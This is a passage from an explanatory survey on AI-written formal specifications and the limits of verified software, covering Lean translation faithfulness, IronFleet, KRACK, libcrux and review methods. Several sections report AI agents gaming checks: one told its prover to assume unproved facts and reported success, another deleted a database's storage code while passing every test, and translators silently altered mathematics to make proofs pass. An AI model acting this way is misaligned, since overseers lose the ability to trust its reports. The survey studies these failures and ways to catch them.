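A specification passed if an AI prover could prove that it accepted each of the roughly 750 correct test results for its problem, and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. Specifications written by human experts passed only 30.5% of the time, and the best model did nearly as well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a weak prover lowers every score. Both the experts and the model would probably score much higher with today's provers.

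*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 cases in which Verus had accepted a program and its model-written contract. The danger in these cases was overestimation. One program returns a shortest list from a collection, but its contract required the right length without requiring the result to come from the collection. Given a collection of [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow [9].

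Only 42.3% of the accepted cases passed three further checks. Many of the others may still be fine, because the only evidence against over half of the flagged contracts was a failed attempt to prove that they matched a reference. Wang and colleagues also picked out 61 suspicious references and judged 36 probably defective.

These studies have different set-ups, so their percentages are not directly comparable. For example, *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on translating plain language into TLA+. In the best results, 26.6% of attempts had valid syntax and 8.6% passed the model checker, whereas nearly all the models in SysMoBench wrote valid TLA+.

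The choice of models matters at least as much:

| Study | Task | Strongest or newest models tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Annotating | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 44.2% of functions, with the fullest contracts |
| Xu and colleagues | Annotating | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6 | 57.5% of the newer programs, with an agent and five rounds of feedback |
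| SIGOPS | Describing | Gemini 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% on supplied properties, without an agent |
| Yang and colleagues | Describing and stating intent | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% of problems |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Stating intent | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% of problems |

Wang and colleagues published in October 2026 but used models that were already old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. None of these studies reports results for GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, although SysMoBench keeps adding new models to its public leaderboard.

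### The easier case of mathematics

Mathematicians have agreed definitions, and most theorems take only a few lines to state, so a reader can compare a formal statement with the original. But small changes can still matter a great deal. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about a continuous function f on a set K. If K is compact (a closed interval, for instance) and not empty, f reaches a maximum somewhere in K:

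there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

Swapping the order gives:

for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)

This is true of every function, because x can simply be y. Lean accepts both statements, and the second is much easier to prove.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems produce valid Lean with the wrong meaning when they translate statements from university textbooks. The paper's own agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the 227 statements, but two AI judges accepted the meaning for only 57.7% of the 227. Human reviewers checked all 67 valid translations that the judges rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

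Most of the improvement in valid Lean came from letting the agent read Lean's error messages and try again, but nearly half of the extra translations did not satisfy the judges. The checker rejects invalid Lean but cannot detect a change of meaning, so an agent can remove an error message by changing the mathematics.

Newer models do much better. As the only judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 21% of the translations it had made itself without tools, compared with 83% of GPT-6 Astra's and 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's. A further review classified only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so some caution is warranted, but the improvement is too large for that to account for it. Translating clear textbook statements may soon be a minor problem.

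Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems preserve errors when translating mathematics into Lean. In *FaithformBench*, they altered correct steps of mathematical reasoning to make them false, then had eight systems translate both versions. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if Lean can prove the translation, the system has silently corrected the mistake.

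In one example, the original step starts from 3^x = 5 and concludes that 3^(x+2) = 45, since 9 × 5 = 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51. A translation system called Kimina correctly made x a real number when given the original version, but made it a natural number when given the false one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so Lean could prove the translation even though 51 is wrong.

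All four systems trained specially for translation often corrected false steps when translating them. The systems that were better at translating correct steps tended to do this more. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less.

AI systems also silently correct mistakes that people make naturally. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students write proofs, experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Some students, for example, had forgotten to transpose a matrix, so its dimensions were incompatible with those of the next one. Lean rejected the product, and the system kept revising the statement until it had repaired the student's mistake.

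A company would have the same problem if its written requirements contained a contradiction. It would want the AI to point this out, because somebody may need to change the requirements, or the part that looks wrong may be what the customer asked for.

### Does it take an expert?

An AI model can ask people what they mean instead of guessing. Given a request to remove duplicates from a list, for example, it can ask whether to keep one copy of each repeated number or none. It can also draft several specifications for an expert to choose from, which may well be quicker than writing one from scratch. DeepMind's researchers worked in a similar way on Signal's code. Wayne was optimistic in *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (Computer Things, 2025), telling readers that there had never been a better time to learn formal specification.

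By March 2026, he had seen what beginners were producing. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, he reports that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude", and goes through one project's AI-written specification in a similar language, Alloy. It defines when a system may import data:

import allowed = (policy permits unsigned data) or (data is signed)

It then checks two properties:

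- If the policy does not permit unsigned data and the data is unsigned, the import is not allowed.
- If the data is signed, the import is allowed.

Both follow immediately from the definition, so they could fail only if someone had mistyped it. The file also did not compile.

Wayne says he sees trivial properties like these in almost every specification that AI writes. He thinks the valuable properties are those that can fail because of concurrency or because of two events several steps apart. He gives one impressive exception, an AI-assisted specification of a storage system with the property that certain reads never return a version older than one already committed. An expert in specification wrote it, and the system already had a complete specification in another language. Wayne suspects it went well for these reasons, and notices that he usually gets better results from a model than his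 clients do. He thinks it would be a real gain if AI cut the practice a beginner needs from 80 hours to 20, but AI might only cut it to 75.

Expertise was not always enough either. Even with explicit instructions, he and a client could not get Claude to write a good liveness property, which requires that something eventually happen.

Wayne warned that his article might be laughably out of date by June, but the later evidence doesn't settle whether it is. Specula got full marks for satisfying properties that people had chosen, while Wayne's complaint is about models choosing them. The newest results in mathematics are for statements that were already clear. The agents in Agarwal and colleagues' tests had expert help from a detailed prompt by Verus specialists and a worked example. None of these studies directly tested Wayne's explanation, which would require giving beginners and experts the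 same model and the same vaguely described system.

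## How can a verified system still be wrong, and how is a specification checked?

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all research prototypes, keep copies of data on several servers and have to cope with crashes and lost messages. The researchers read the code and specifications and fuzzed the network and the disk. They also checked whether each bug they found in one system occurred in the other two. They found 16 bugs:

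| Where the error lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and users | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

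None of the 16 was a mistake in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, although the team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for such mistakes. In a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. But protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs prevented such bugs.

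### Errors around the proof

Most of the bugs were in the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. The connecting code relied on assumptions about the operating system that nobody had checked. Verdi's code, for example, was written as if each client request would arrive in one piece. Networks often split requests, and a partial one crashed the server.

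Another crash came from code generated from the verified part of Verdi, whose proof did not cover memory use. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, a function on the leading server called itself so many times that it ran out of memory.

In the tool failure, the 64-bit prover in IronFleet's package could not start because the package's libraries were 32-bit. The build tool read the line reporting zero errors but stopped before the line reporting the crash, so it passed every program, including one that asserted "false".

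### IronFleet's missing requirement

Suppose a customer's phone sends a bank a request to add £10 to an account, and the reply gets lost. The phone resends the request, and the bank must recognise it as a duplicate. IronFleet's code detected duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

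IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission. They had specified linearizability, which roughly means that a group of servers behaves like a single server, and they understood this not to cover duplicates. They added a comment saying so. Anyone who read "linearizable" the way Fonseca and colleagues did would have relied on a guarantee that the proof did not give.

### Two proofs and a gap between them

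In 2017, the KRACK attack broke WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi. Researchers had proved in 2005 that WPA2's handshake gives a laptop and a router a secret key. Others had proved WPA2's encryption secure, provided that nobody uses the same key twice with the same nonce, a number meant for a single use. WPA2 gets its nonces by counting packets.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to restart the count:

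1. The router sends the third message of the handshake. The laptop installs the key and sets its counter to 0.
2. The laptop sends a confirmation, which the attacker blocks.
3. The laptop starts sending encrypted data, and its counter goes up.
4. The router, having received no confirmation, sends the third message again.
5. The laptop installs the same key again and sets the counter back to 0.

To encrypt a message m, the laptop combines it with a string of bits k that depends only on the key and the nonce. The operation, ⊕, gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the laptop encrypts two messages with the same k, then

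c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The key has dropped out. An attacker who can guess m₁, which may be a standard greeting, can now work out m₂.

Both proofs were still valid. The attacker never learned the key, as the handshake proof guaranteed, but that proof did not limit how often a device could install the key. The encryption proof assumed that nonces never repeat, and nobody had shown that the handshake ensured this. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) attributes the failure to people analysing the two parts only in isolation. It also notes that the Wi-Fi standard had no formal description of the handshake's states, so programmers had to work from scattered pseudocode.

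Vanhoef and Piessens got around the first countermeasures against KRACK in 2018, including one that the standards body had adopted. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first model detailed enough to show the attack. The usual assumption of perfect encryption would have hidden KRACK, so they let the attacker exploit repeated nonces. They also included features that seem to have little to do with security, such as a power-saving mode. The model exhibited KRACK when it had no countermeasures, and they proved that with some of the later countermeasures the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides.

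### Wrong specifications in a cryptographic library

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports two known mistakes in the specifications of HACL*, the verified library in Firefox and Linux, in nine years of use. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan, one of HACL*'s creators, now works at Cryspen, which makes a newer library, libcrux. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

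Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) answered him the same day with three mistakes (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen). One was in the specification of ML-KEM, which rounds some numbers to d bits to save space and later expands them again. The standard's formula for expanding y is

(3,329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

Adding half the divisor before rounding down rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The libcrux specification instead added 1,664, which is the right number for the compression formula, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the answer should be 0, but the specification gave 1,664 / 2 = 832.

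The code used the correct formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. The checker reported no failure because the build settings made it accept that module without checking its proofs. A second formula in the specification left out a step. The third mistake was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit in one bit, which was also accepted without being checked. The project's documentation listed the affected modules as verified.

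Symbolic Software is in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Bhargavan's statement may also be literally true, since the code was correct in both cases where the specification was mistaken. These mistakes would have become dangerous if somebody had changed the code to match the specification.

In a further report, Symbolic Software (2026) described two places where libcrux's ML-DSA code departed from the standard. Cryspen fixed both in March. Symbolic Software also found a false description of some processor instructions, which undermined the proofs that relied on it. Kobeissi, whose company is Symbolic Software, found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He says the two projects differ considerably in how clearly they document what they have proved and whether they rerun the proofs automatically.

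### Two swapped fields in SSH

AI agents made similar mistakes when Tobias Philipp, of the German company secunet, had them write security software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for verification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that the agents produced most of the 77,700 lines of code, and that the SPARK prover established all 49,280 facts it had to check. Philipp gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. One encryption method, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of his time, while comparable work by hand took a junior developer six weeks. He calls this single comparison illustrative.

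The agents proved functional correctness for several basic algorithms, such as AES and the SHA-2 hash functions. They mostly proved only that the code for the newer quantum-resistant algorithms and the network protocols cannot crash.

One of those protocols was SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Its standard derives each encryption key as

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

where ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. K is the secret the two computers have agreed on, H is a hash of the handshake, and X is a letter that says which key this is. The agent's program put X before H. Every proof succeeded, and so did the handshake, because the checks in it depend only on H. The mistake came to light when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two computers both running the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and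 understood each other perfectly.

The agent's FrodoKEM code also had a bug that the proof did not catch. The code always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the algorithm but wrong for the larger ones. It passed on the official test inputs for the smallest version, but those for the larger versions exposed the bug. Neither bug contradicted anything the agents had proved, since no specification required the right key or the right encoding.

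### When one AI writes everything

A verified component has some redundancy. As Fonseca and colleagues explain, it can violate a property only if the program has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching flaw that hides it. Suppose a programmer and a specification writer each misread one requirement in 20. If their mistakes are independent, they both misread only one requirement in 400, and even then they may misread it differently. But if an AI model with the same error rate reads each requirement once and then writes both the program and the specification, it makes matching mistakes on one requirement in 20.

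An AI may also weaken the statement being proved to make the proof easier. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent has an incentive to do this if its reward depends on the proof succeeding. Philipp saw something similar early on, when an agent that could not prove some facts about ML-KEM told the prover to assume them and then reported success. He added a rule against this to its instructions. The agent later used a setting to exclude code from proof altogether in many places. Because that setting is legitimate for some code, such as network connections, he relied on written rules and human review instead of banning it completely.

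### What did the proof require?

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much AI-written proofs require of a program. They rebuilt an earlier system in which an AI model, now Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny and a tool translates them into Python. In Dafny, an "ensures" clause states what must be true when a piece of code finishes. Without one, Dafny still checks that the code stops and doesn't crash, but not that it returns the right answer.

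Vempaty and colleagues report three levels. At level 1, Dafny accepts the program. At level 2, the program also has at least one ensures clause. At level 3, at least one of these clauses uses a definition from a separate specification file.

| Benchmark | Level 1, share of all attempts | Level 2, share of accepted programs | Level 3, share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
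| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

About 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no ensures clause, so the 99.1% does not mean that nearly all the programs were proved correct.

According to the paper, a specification can fail level 3 without being vacuous. A clause such as "result = 2 × x" is meaningful without using a separate definition. A clause that does use one may still require nothing, if the definition is always true. The examples in the system's instructions had no ensures clauses, and the model may have copied their form. The gap also does not show that the programs were wrong, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the basic tests.

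Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program that fails level 3. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed tests the AI had not seen. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also be responsible.

Their example of a weak specification is for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The specification file defines "MaxCorrect" as

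result ≥ 0

and the program promises to satisfy MaxCorrect. This passes level 3 because the clause uses a definition from the file. A program that always returns 0 can therefore pass verification, even though the largest number in [5, 3, 7] is 7. In another version, MaxCorrect is defined properly but the program has no ensures clause, so it can again return 0. Level 3 catches that version.

### Running the specification on good and bad outputs

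One way to find such a weakness is to turn the specification into a small program and run it on outputs that people already know to be right or wrong. Vempaty and colleagues used a tool called Post2Exe for this. For the list [5, 3, 7], four possible specifications of the maximum give these verdicts:

| Specification | 7 | 5 | 1,000 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
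| No number in the list is larger than the result | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| The result is in the list | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Only the last specification gives the right verdict every time. Someone who tested only the wrong output 0 would also have approved the second and third. Correct answers are worth testing too, because the first specification rejects the correct answer, −3, for the list [−5, −3]. The last specification rejects every answer for an empty list, so its author has to exclude empty lists or decide what the function should return for them.

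The method takes little work and needs no proof. A single test with y = 0 would have exposed the wrong number in libcrux's specification. However, the method detects a missing requirement only if one of the chosen outputs violates it. On one set of Rust problems, Vempaty and colleagues applied a stricter set of checks, including Post2Exe, to 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 passed, so a correct program often came with an inadequate specification.

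### Breaking the program on purpose

Mutation testing, which hardware engineers use to check their assertions, also works for software. A simple program for finding the maximum of a list stores the first number and replaces it whenever a later number is larger. Removing the replacement step makes the program return the first number. If the specification requires only that the result be in the list, the proof should still succeed, which would show that the specification is incomplete.

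Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet with a tool that randomly disables pieces of code. When they ran it on three functions, it found ways to disable duplicate detection without failing verification, after averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts.

If the proof fails after such a change, the top-level specification doesn't necessarily forbid the new behaviour. IronFleet's code has to match a separate, more abstract description of its protocol, so changing only one of them breaks the proof even if the top-level specification allows the new behaviour. The tool therefore had to find changes to both that kept them consistent. Breaking the program also can't reveal a requirement missing from both the specification and the program, because there is no code to disable.

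### Proving what should follow

Engineers can check a specification by trying to prove facts that should follow from it if it is right. A list has only one maximum, so any two results that satisfy the specification should be equal. Suppose r and s both satisfy the last specification in the table. Since s is in the list and no number in the list is larger than r, r ≥ s. By the same argument s ≥ r, so r = s. The proof fails for the specification "the result is at least 0", because 0 and 7 both satisfy it.

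Fonseca and colleagues used a similar method to confirm the gap in IronFleet. They combined its specification with that of a simple counter, then proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value. It could jump from 0 to 50, for example, which is clearly not what anyone wanted.

Another useful check is to prove that the specification's assumptions can all be true at once. The translation that required a whole number x with 3^x = 5 would fail this check, because no such number exists.

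These proofs work for all inputs, but somebody has to think of the right consequences to prove. For example, proving that the specified result is unique would not reveal that someone had specified the minimum of a list instead of the maximum, since a list has only one of each.

### Testing the model against the program

Engineers can test a model against the real program on random inputs, just as they test a fast program against a reference implementation. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this for any model that can run, because it finds some translation mistakes with little effort. They prefer translation by fixed rules to translation by a language model, since correcting one faulty rule repairs every later translation. Such rules need checking too. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, reports cases where the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for its prover can distort properties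 that matter for security.

Engineers can test assumptions about a system's environment in a similar way. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages and interrupts disk writes, as a real operating system may do. Together with their other tests, it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Comparing a program with its model won't reveal a misreading that both share, so it helps to also compare the program with something other people wrote, such as OpenSSH. To get more independent comparisons, Philipp suggests that several AI agents could each write a program from the same standard, or standards bodies could publish formal specifications alongside the prose. Separate agents might still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

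### Independent review

A person still has to compare the specification with what its users want. Automatic checks can help, but someone first has to choose the bad outputs, consequences or comparison program those checks use. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that, ideally, people who did not write the specification should write its tests.

Review can find mistakes in a specification, but only if someone does it. The wrong number in libcrux's specification had been there since its first version, in August 2024, although the program had the correct formula all along. Symbolic Software says it found the mistakes by reading carefully. Reviewers are worse at noticing what is missing. Fonseca and colleagues were looking for mistakes, but they say it was not obvious to them at first that IronFleet's specification allowed duplicates.

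The form of a specification also affects how easily people can review it. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* argues that a theorem has to be readable as well as rigorous. Otherwise, people may learn of a proof that the WPA2 handshake is secure and stop looking for attacks, without noticing what the proof left out.

### GitHub's PDD Kit

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype made with Microsoft Research, is built around this kind of review. It is for teams whose AI agents produce more code than anyone can read. Before an agent writes the code, the team answers the kit's questions about what the software should do, and the kit records the answers in plain language in an "intent artifact". Two people must approve this document. The kit turns what it can into a formal specification for the verifier Verus, which checks the agent's code against it. Tests cover the rest,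 such as code from other companies, and the kit labels each result to show whether it rests on a proof or on tests.

One of GitHub's examples of intent is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens" (a token is a digital pass). A formal version might be

issued(token, account) ∧ admin(token) ⇒ admin(account)

A program that never issues a token satisfies this. Reviewers would have to notice that administrators also need to get their tokens, and decide what happens to a token when its owner stops being an administrator. Because reviewers answer the kit's questions before any code exists, they aren't tempted to accept whatever the program does.

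The kit's weak point is the translation from plain language to Verus. GitHub says users need no background in formal methods, but a reviewer who can't read the formal version can approve only the plain-language one and has to trust that the AI translated it faithfully. GitHub has published the design but no measurements of how many mistakes it prevents.

### How many lines can people review?

None of these studies measured how fast people can review a specification. Suppose a specialist can check 100 lines an hour against a standard. HACL*'s original 800 lines would take one working day, and seL4's 4,900 about six. The 26,000 trusted lines behind AlphaProof Code's proof about Signal would take 260 hours, or six and a half weeks. A second reviewer would double the total hours. That much work is reasonable for a messaging app that millions of people rely on, but hard to justify for an internal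 tool that changes every month.

Reviewers can save time if the specification follows a published standard line by line, or if they have already checked its definitions for an earlier project. They can also concentrate on the few hundred lines where verified code interacts with the network and the disk. But length is only a rough guide to how hard the review will be. The mistake in libcrux's specification was a single number, and IronFleet's specification was flawed even though no line in it was wrong.

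## Which kinds of software does cheap proof bring within reach?

Most people who forecast the future of verification now assume that proofs will be easy to produce. They disagree about how much software will benefit, largely because they disagree about how much a specification has to cover.

### Four forecasts

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that for most systems, bugs had cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, and that cheaper proofs would change this. He also wanted proofs to replace human review of AI-written code. He expected writing the specification to become the main challenge, but was not very worried because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof by hand. But when an agent can verify a cryptographic library in half a day, writing the specification may well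 take longer than the proof. Kleppmann suspected that the last obstacle would be cultural, since engineers would have to notice that the methods had become practical.

In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) interviews Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, who envisions a verified software stack in which verified programs run on verified libraries, compilers and so on. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, such a stack would need a single formal definition of each major language, compilers that come with proofs, and common foundations for proof tools so that a theorem from one can be used in another. Researchers have produced dozens of incompatible definitions of C, computer memory and concurrency. In this view, the main job left is to connect proofs to each other.

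In the other Galois essay, Dodds predicts that progress will stall after compilers and microkernels because AI cannot tell people what to want. But better tools have made programming available to hundreds of millions of people, and he thinks the same might happen with specification.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) writes that verification has already gone mainstream. His evidence is a boom in start-ups and interest from people who lead AI coding tools, which shows enthusiasm more than use. But he thinks correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can prove some things about a seat but have no formula for what makes it good.

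These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Dodds is writing about complete specifications, Kleppmann about whatever properties developers care about. A shop whose software provably never loses money, but whose refund rules nobody has formalised, would fit both forecasts. Dodds and Kleppmann disagree about how much a partial guarantee is worth, which depends on how engineers get one.

### One property for many programs

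In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from those specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A universal property needs only one specification, so the work of writing and checking it need not be repeated for each program. Anthropic and Theorem proved such a property for multiple libraries. A programming language can also enforce a universal property by rejecting any program that might violate it.

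Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging site in Lean, written almost entirely by Claude Code. Carelessly written websites look up a user by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a database command, so an attacker can type a command instead of an email address. This site's database library sends the typed text separately from the command, so the database never runs it, and nobody had to specify or prove this for each page.

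A voting program can have every universal property and still count one person's vote twice. The list of universal properties is growing. Hellerstein gives the example of Hydro, which prevents a class of elusive bugs in distributed programs. But "one vote per voter" is specific to voting, so somebody has to write it down for the voting program.

### A few rules for the part that matters

Dodds thinks that most systems do obey a formal specification in some core area, surrounded by behaviour that nobody has settled. Cheap proof makes it worthwhile to verify the core alone. For a payment system, Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, suggests the rules that money cannot disappear during a transfer and that no transaction charges a customer twice. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, experiments with adding a single rule to the automatic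 checks on an inventory system:

stock ≥ 0

This rule is weaker than it looks. Suppose a shop has received one coat, and two orders for it arrive at the same moment. Each order reads a stock of 1, subtracts 1 and writes back 0. Stock never went below zero, but two customers have bought the same coat. A second rule catches the mistake:

stock + sold = received

Here the left side is 0 + 2 and the right side is 1. Once the shop accepts returns, the rule needs another term.

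Rules such as "no money may disappear" suit software that handles money, stock, votes or permissions. They are short, hardly anyone disputes them, and they stay the same when prices and promotions change. They don't help with the discount on a returned pair of shoes, where the difficulty is deciding what the shop wants. Each rule also excludes only the mistakes it covers, so a bank could send £30 to the wrong person without breaking the rule against money disappearing.

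The guarantee covers only the specified rules, so users need to know what those rules are. Only a few statements about the RealWorld site have proofs, and its author warns that any code without a theorem is only as reliable as its tests. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they verified. GitHub's PDD Kit labels each result as proved or tested.

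### Redoing the proof after every change

Verification used to suit only software that rarely changed, because people had to repair the proof after each change. That matters much less if an agent can do the repairs. Even re-proving a library like curve25519-dalek from scratch every week would cost about $24,000 a year, at the first AI proof's price of $467.

For example, AI agents kept changing lean-zip, the verified compression program, to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change. If a change broke the proof that decompression undoes compression, the agents had to repair the proof before the change could be accepted. Lorica reports that in one benchmark lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77. Other highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. De Moura describes proofs as guardrails that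 let AI try optimisations engineers might otherwise avoid.

Repeated optimisation can degrade any property the specification leaves out. Lean-zip's theorem doesn't cover file size, for example, so the benchmark has to measure that as well as time. Lorica also describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly removing the code that stored the data, and the database still passed every test. A proof would have prevented this only if the specification had required the database to keep the data it receives.

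The method also needs a theorem that stays the same while the code changes. A compression library has one, because decompression will always have to undo compression. A shop's refund rules, however, can change. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an agent can redo the proof overnight, but somebody first has to change the specification and decide which period applies to earlier purchases.

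The proof has to be about the code itself. If engineers prove something about a separate model, they can change the program without changing the model, and the old proof will still pass. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the main limits of TLA+.

### Redesigning software around small parts

Engineers can avoid specifying a messy system by rebuilding it so that the important guarantees depend on a small part with a clear boundary. On Boeing's helicopter, for example, the seL4 kernel could contain an attacker who already controlled the onboard Linux system.

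Engineers can also design a system so that others can check its answers. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) considers this part of building anything reliable. Before an outside firm, Jepsen, tested TigerBeetle, the database he works on, the TigerBeetle team made its internal timestamps visible to the testers. A database that handles many requests at once could process them in many orders, each with different correct results. The timestamps show which order the database chose, so testers can replay the requests one at a time in a simple reference implementation and compare the results. Without that information, a reference implementation is much harder to use as a specification.

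Removing code also helps, because removed features don't need to be specified. In *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, Rohlf (2026) uses AI to map which code a particular installation can reach, then removes or blocks the code that installation doesn't need. His aim is security rather than proof, and the remaining code can still have bugs.

Rewriting software also takes less work than it used to. The server side of the RealWorld site took 1,033 lines of Lean, fewer than the versions in TypeScript (1,267), Go (1,371) and C# (2,396). The Lean version is not ready for heavy use, since it handles only a few thousand requests per second and Lean's monthly releases often break the libraries it relies on. But writing an ordinary web application in a language that supports proof no longer seems far-fetched.

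This approach has trouble with whatever lies between the parts. Wayne, in *Why Specifications Don't Compose*, explains that beginners expect specifications to divide into independent modules, as programs do, and that this turns out to be difficult. Suppose a shop has a verified payment service, which never charges twice for an order, and a verified warehouse service, which never promises the same coat to two people. A customer could still pay for a coat that the warehouse never reserved. The missing rule is

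charged(order) ⇒ reserved(order)

and it isn't part of either service's specification. It may not even be true at every moment, because one of the two events has to happen first, and the network can fail in between. Somebody has to decide how long the mismatch may last and who puts it right. WPA2 failed in a similar gap between two proofs.

Dodds doubts that requiring engineers to start from a rigorous formal specification would be worthwhile for most systems. That objection is weaker if software becomes easier to rewrite, but a new system must still do what users of the old one rely on, including undocumented behaviour.

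### Sixteen fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

Formalising part of a program can reveal bugs even without a complete specification. In September 2026, Boris Cherny made 16 fixes to the Claude Agent SDK after Claude Opus 5.5 formalised parts of it in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. Some of the bugs were race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order of events.

Mészáros and colleagues' tutorial shows how a formal model exposes this kind of error. Three computers vote for a leader, and there must never be two leaders at once. The model checker visits all 38 of the model's possible states. If the rules let a computer vote twice, the checker prints a six-step sequence that ends with two leaders. An engineer can then look for the same sequence in the real program. With nine computers, the model has more than a million states, and a person would struggle to find the bad sequence without the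 checker.

Somebody can easily check a bug report by running the program and seeing it fail, so it hardly matters if the model that led to the report was inaccurate. An inaccurate model would matter for a claim that the SDK had no bugs, because, as Tolmach and Klaus point out, Claude could have left an error path out of the model without any proof failing.

The case therefore shows that formalising code can find bugs with very little human effort, even when nobody has a specification for all of it. It doesn't show how many bugs remain, or that the formal part was necessary. Showing that it was necessary would require comparing the results with those from asking Claude to look for bugs in the same code.

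Race conditions are also the bugs that TLA+ is best at finding. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) lists properties that TLA+ cannot naturally express. One is that "delete" followed by "undo" restores the original document. Another is that a game is winnable, which requires only that some sequence of moves leads to a win, whereas TLA+ checks what is true of every sequence. TLA+ also can't directly compare two runs, as the confidentiality theorem for seL4 does. Some of these limits have workarounds, but no formal method can check a property that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

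AI can sometimes supply the property as well. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (b-erdem, 2026) describes a tool in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes both a model and an invariant from a program's code. For the database etcd, the model checker found a violation that matched a bug report from April 2026. Claude could not have remembered the report, because its training data ended earlier. This is a single success, but in most benchmarks of AI-written specifications, people had supplied the property in advance.

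### Looking for logic bugs

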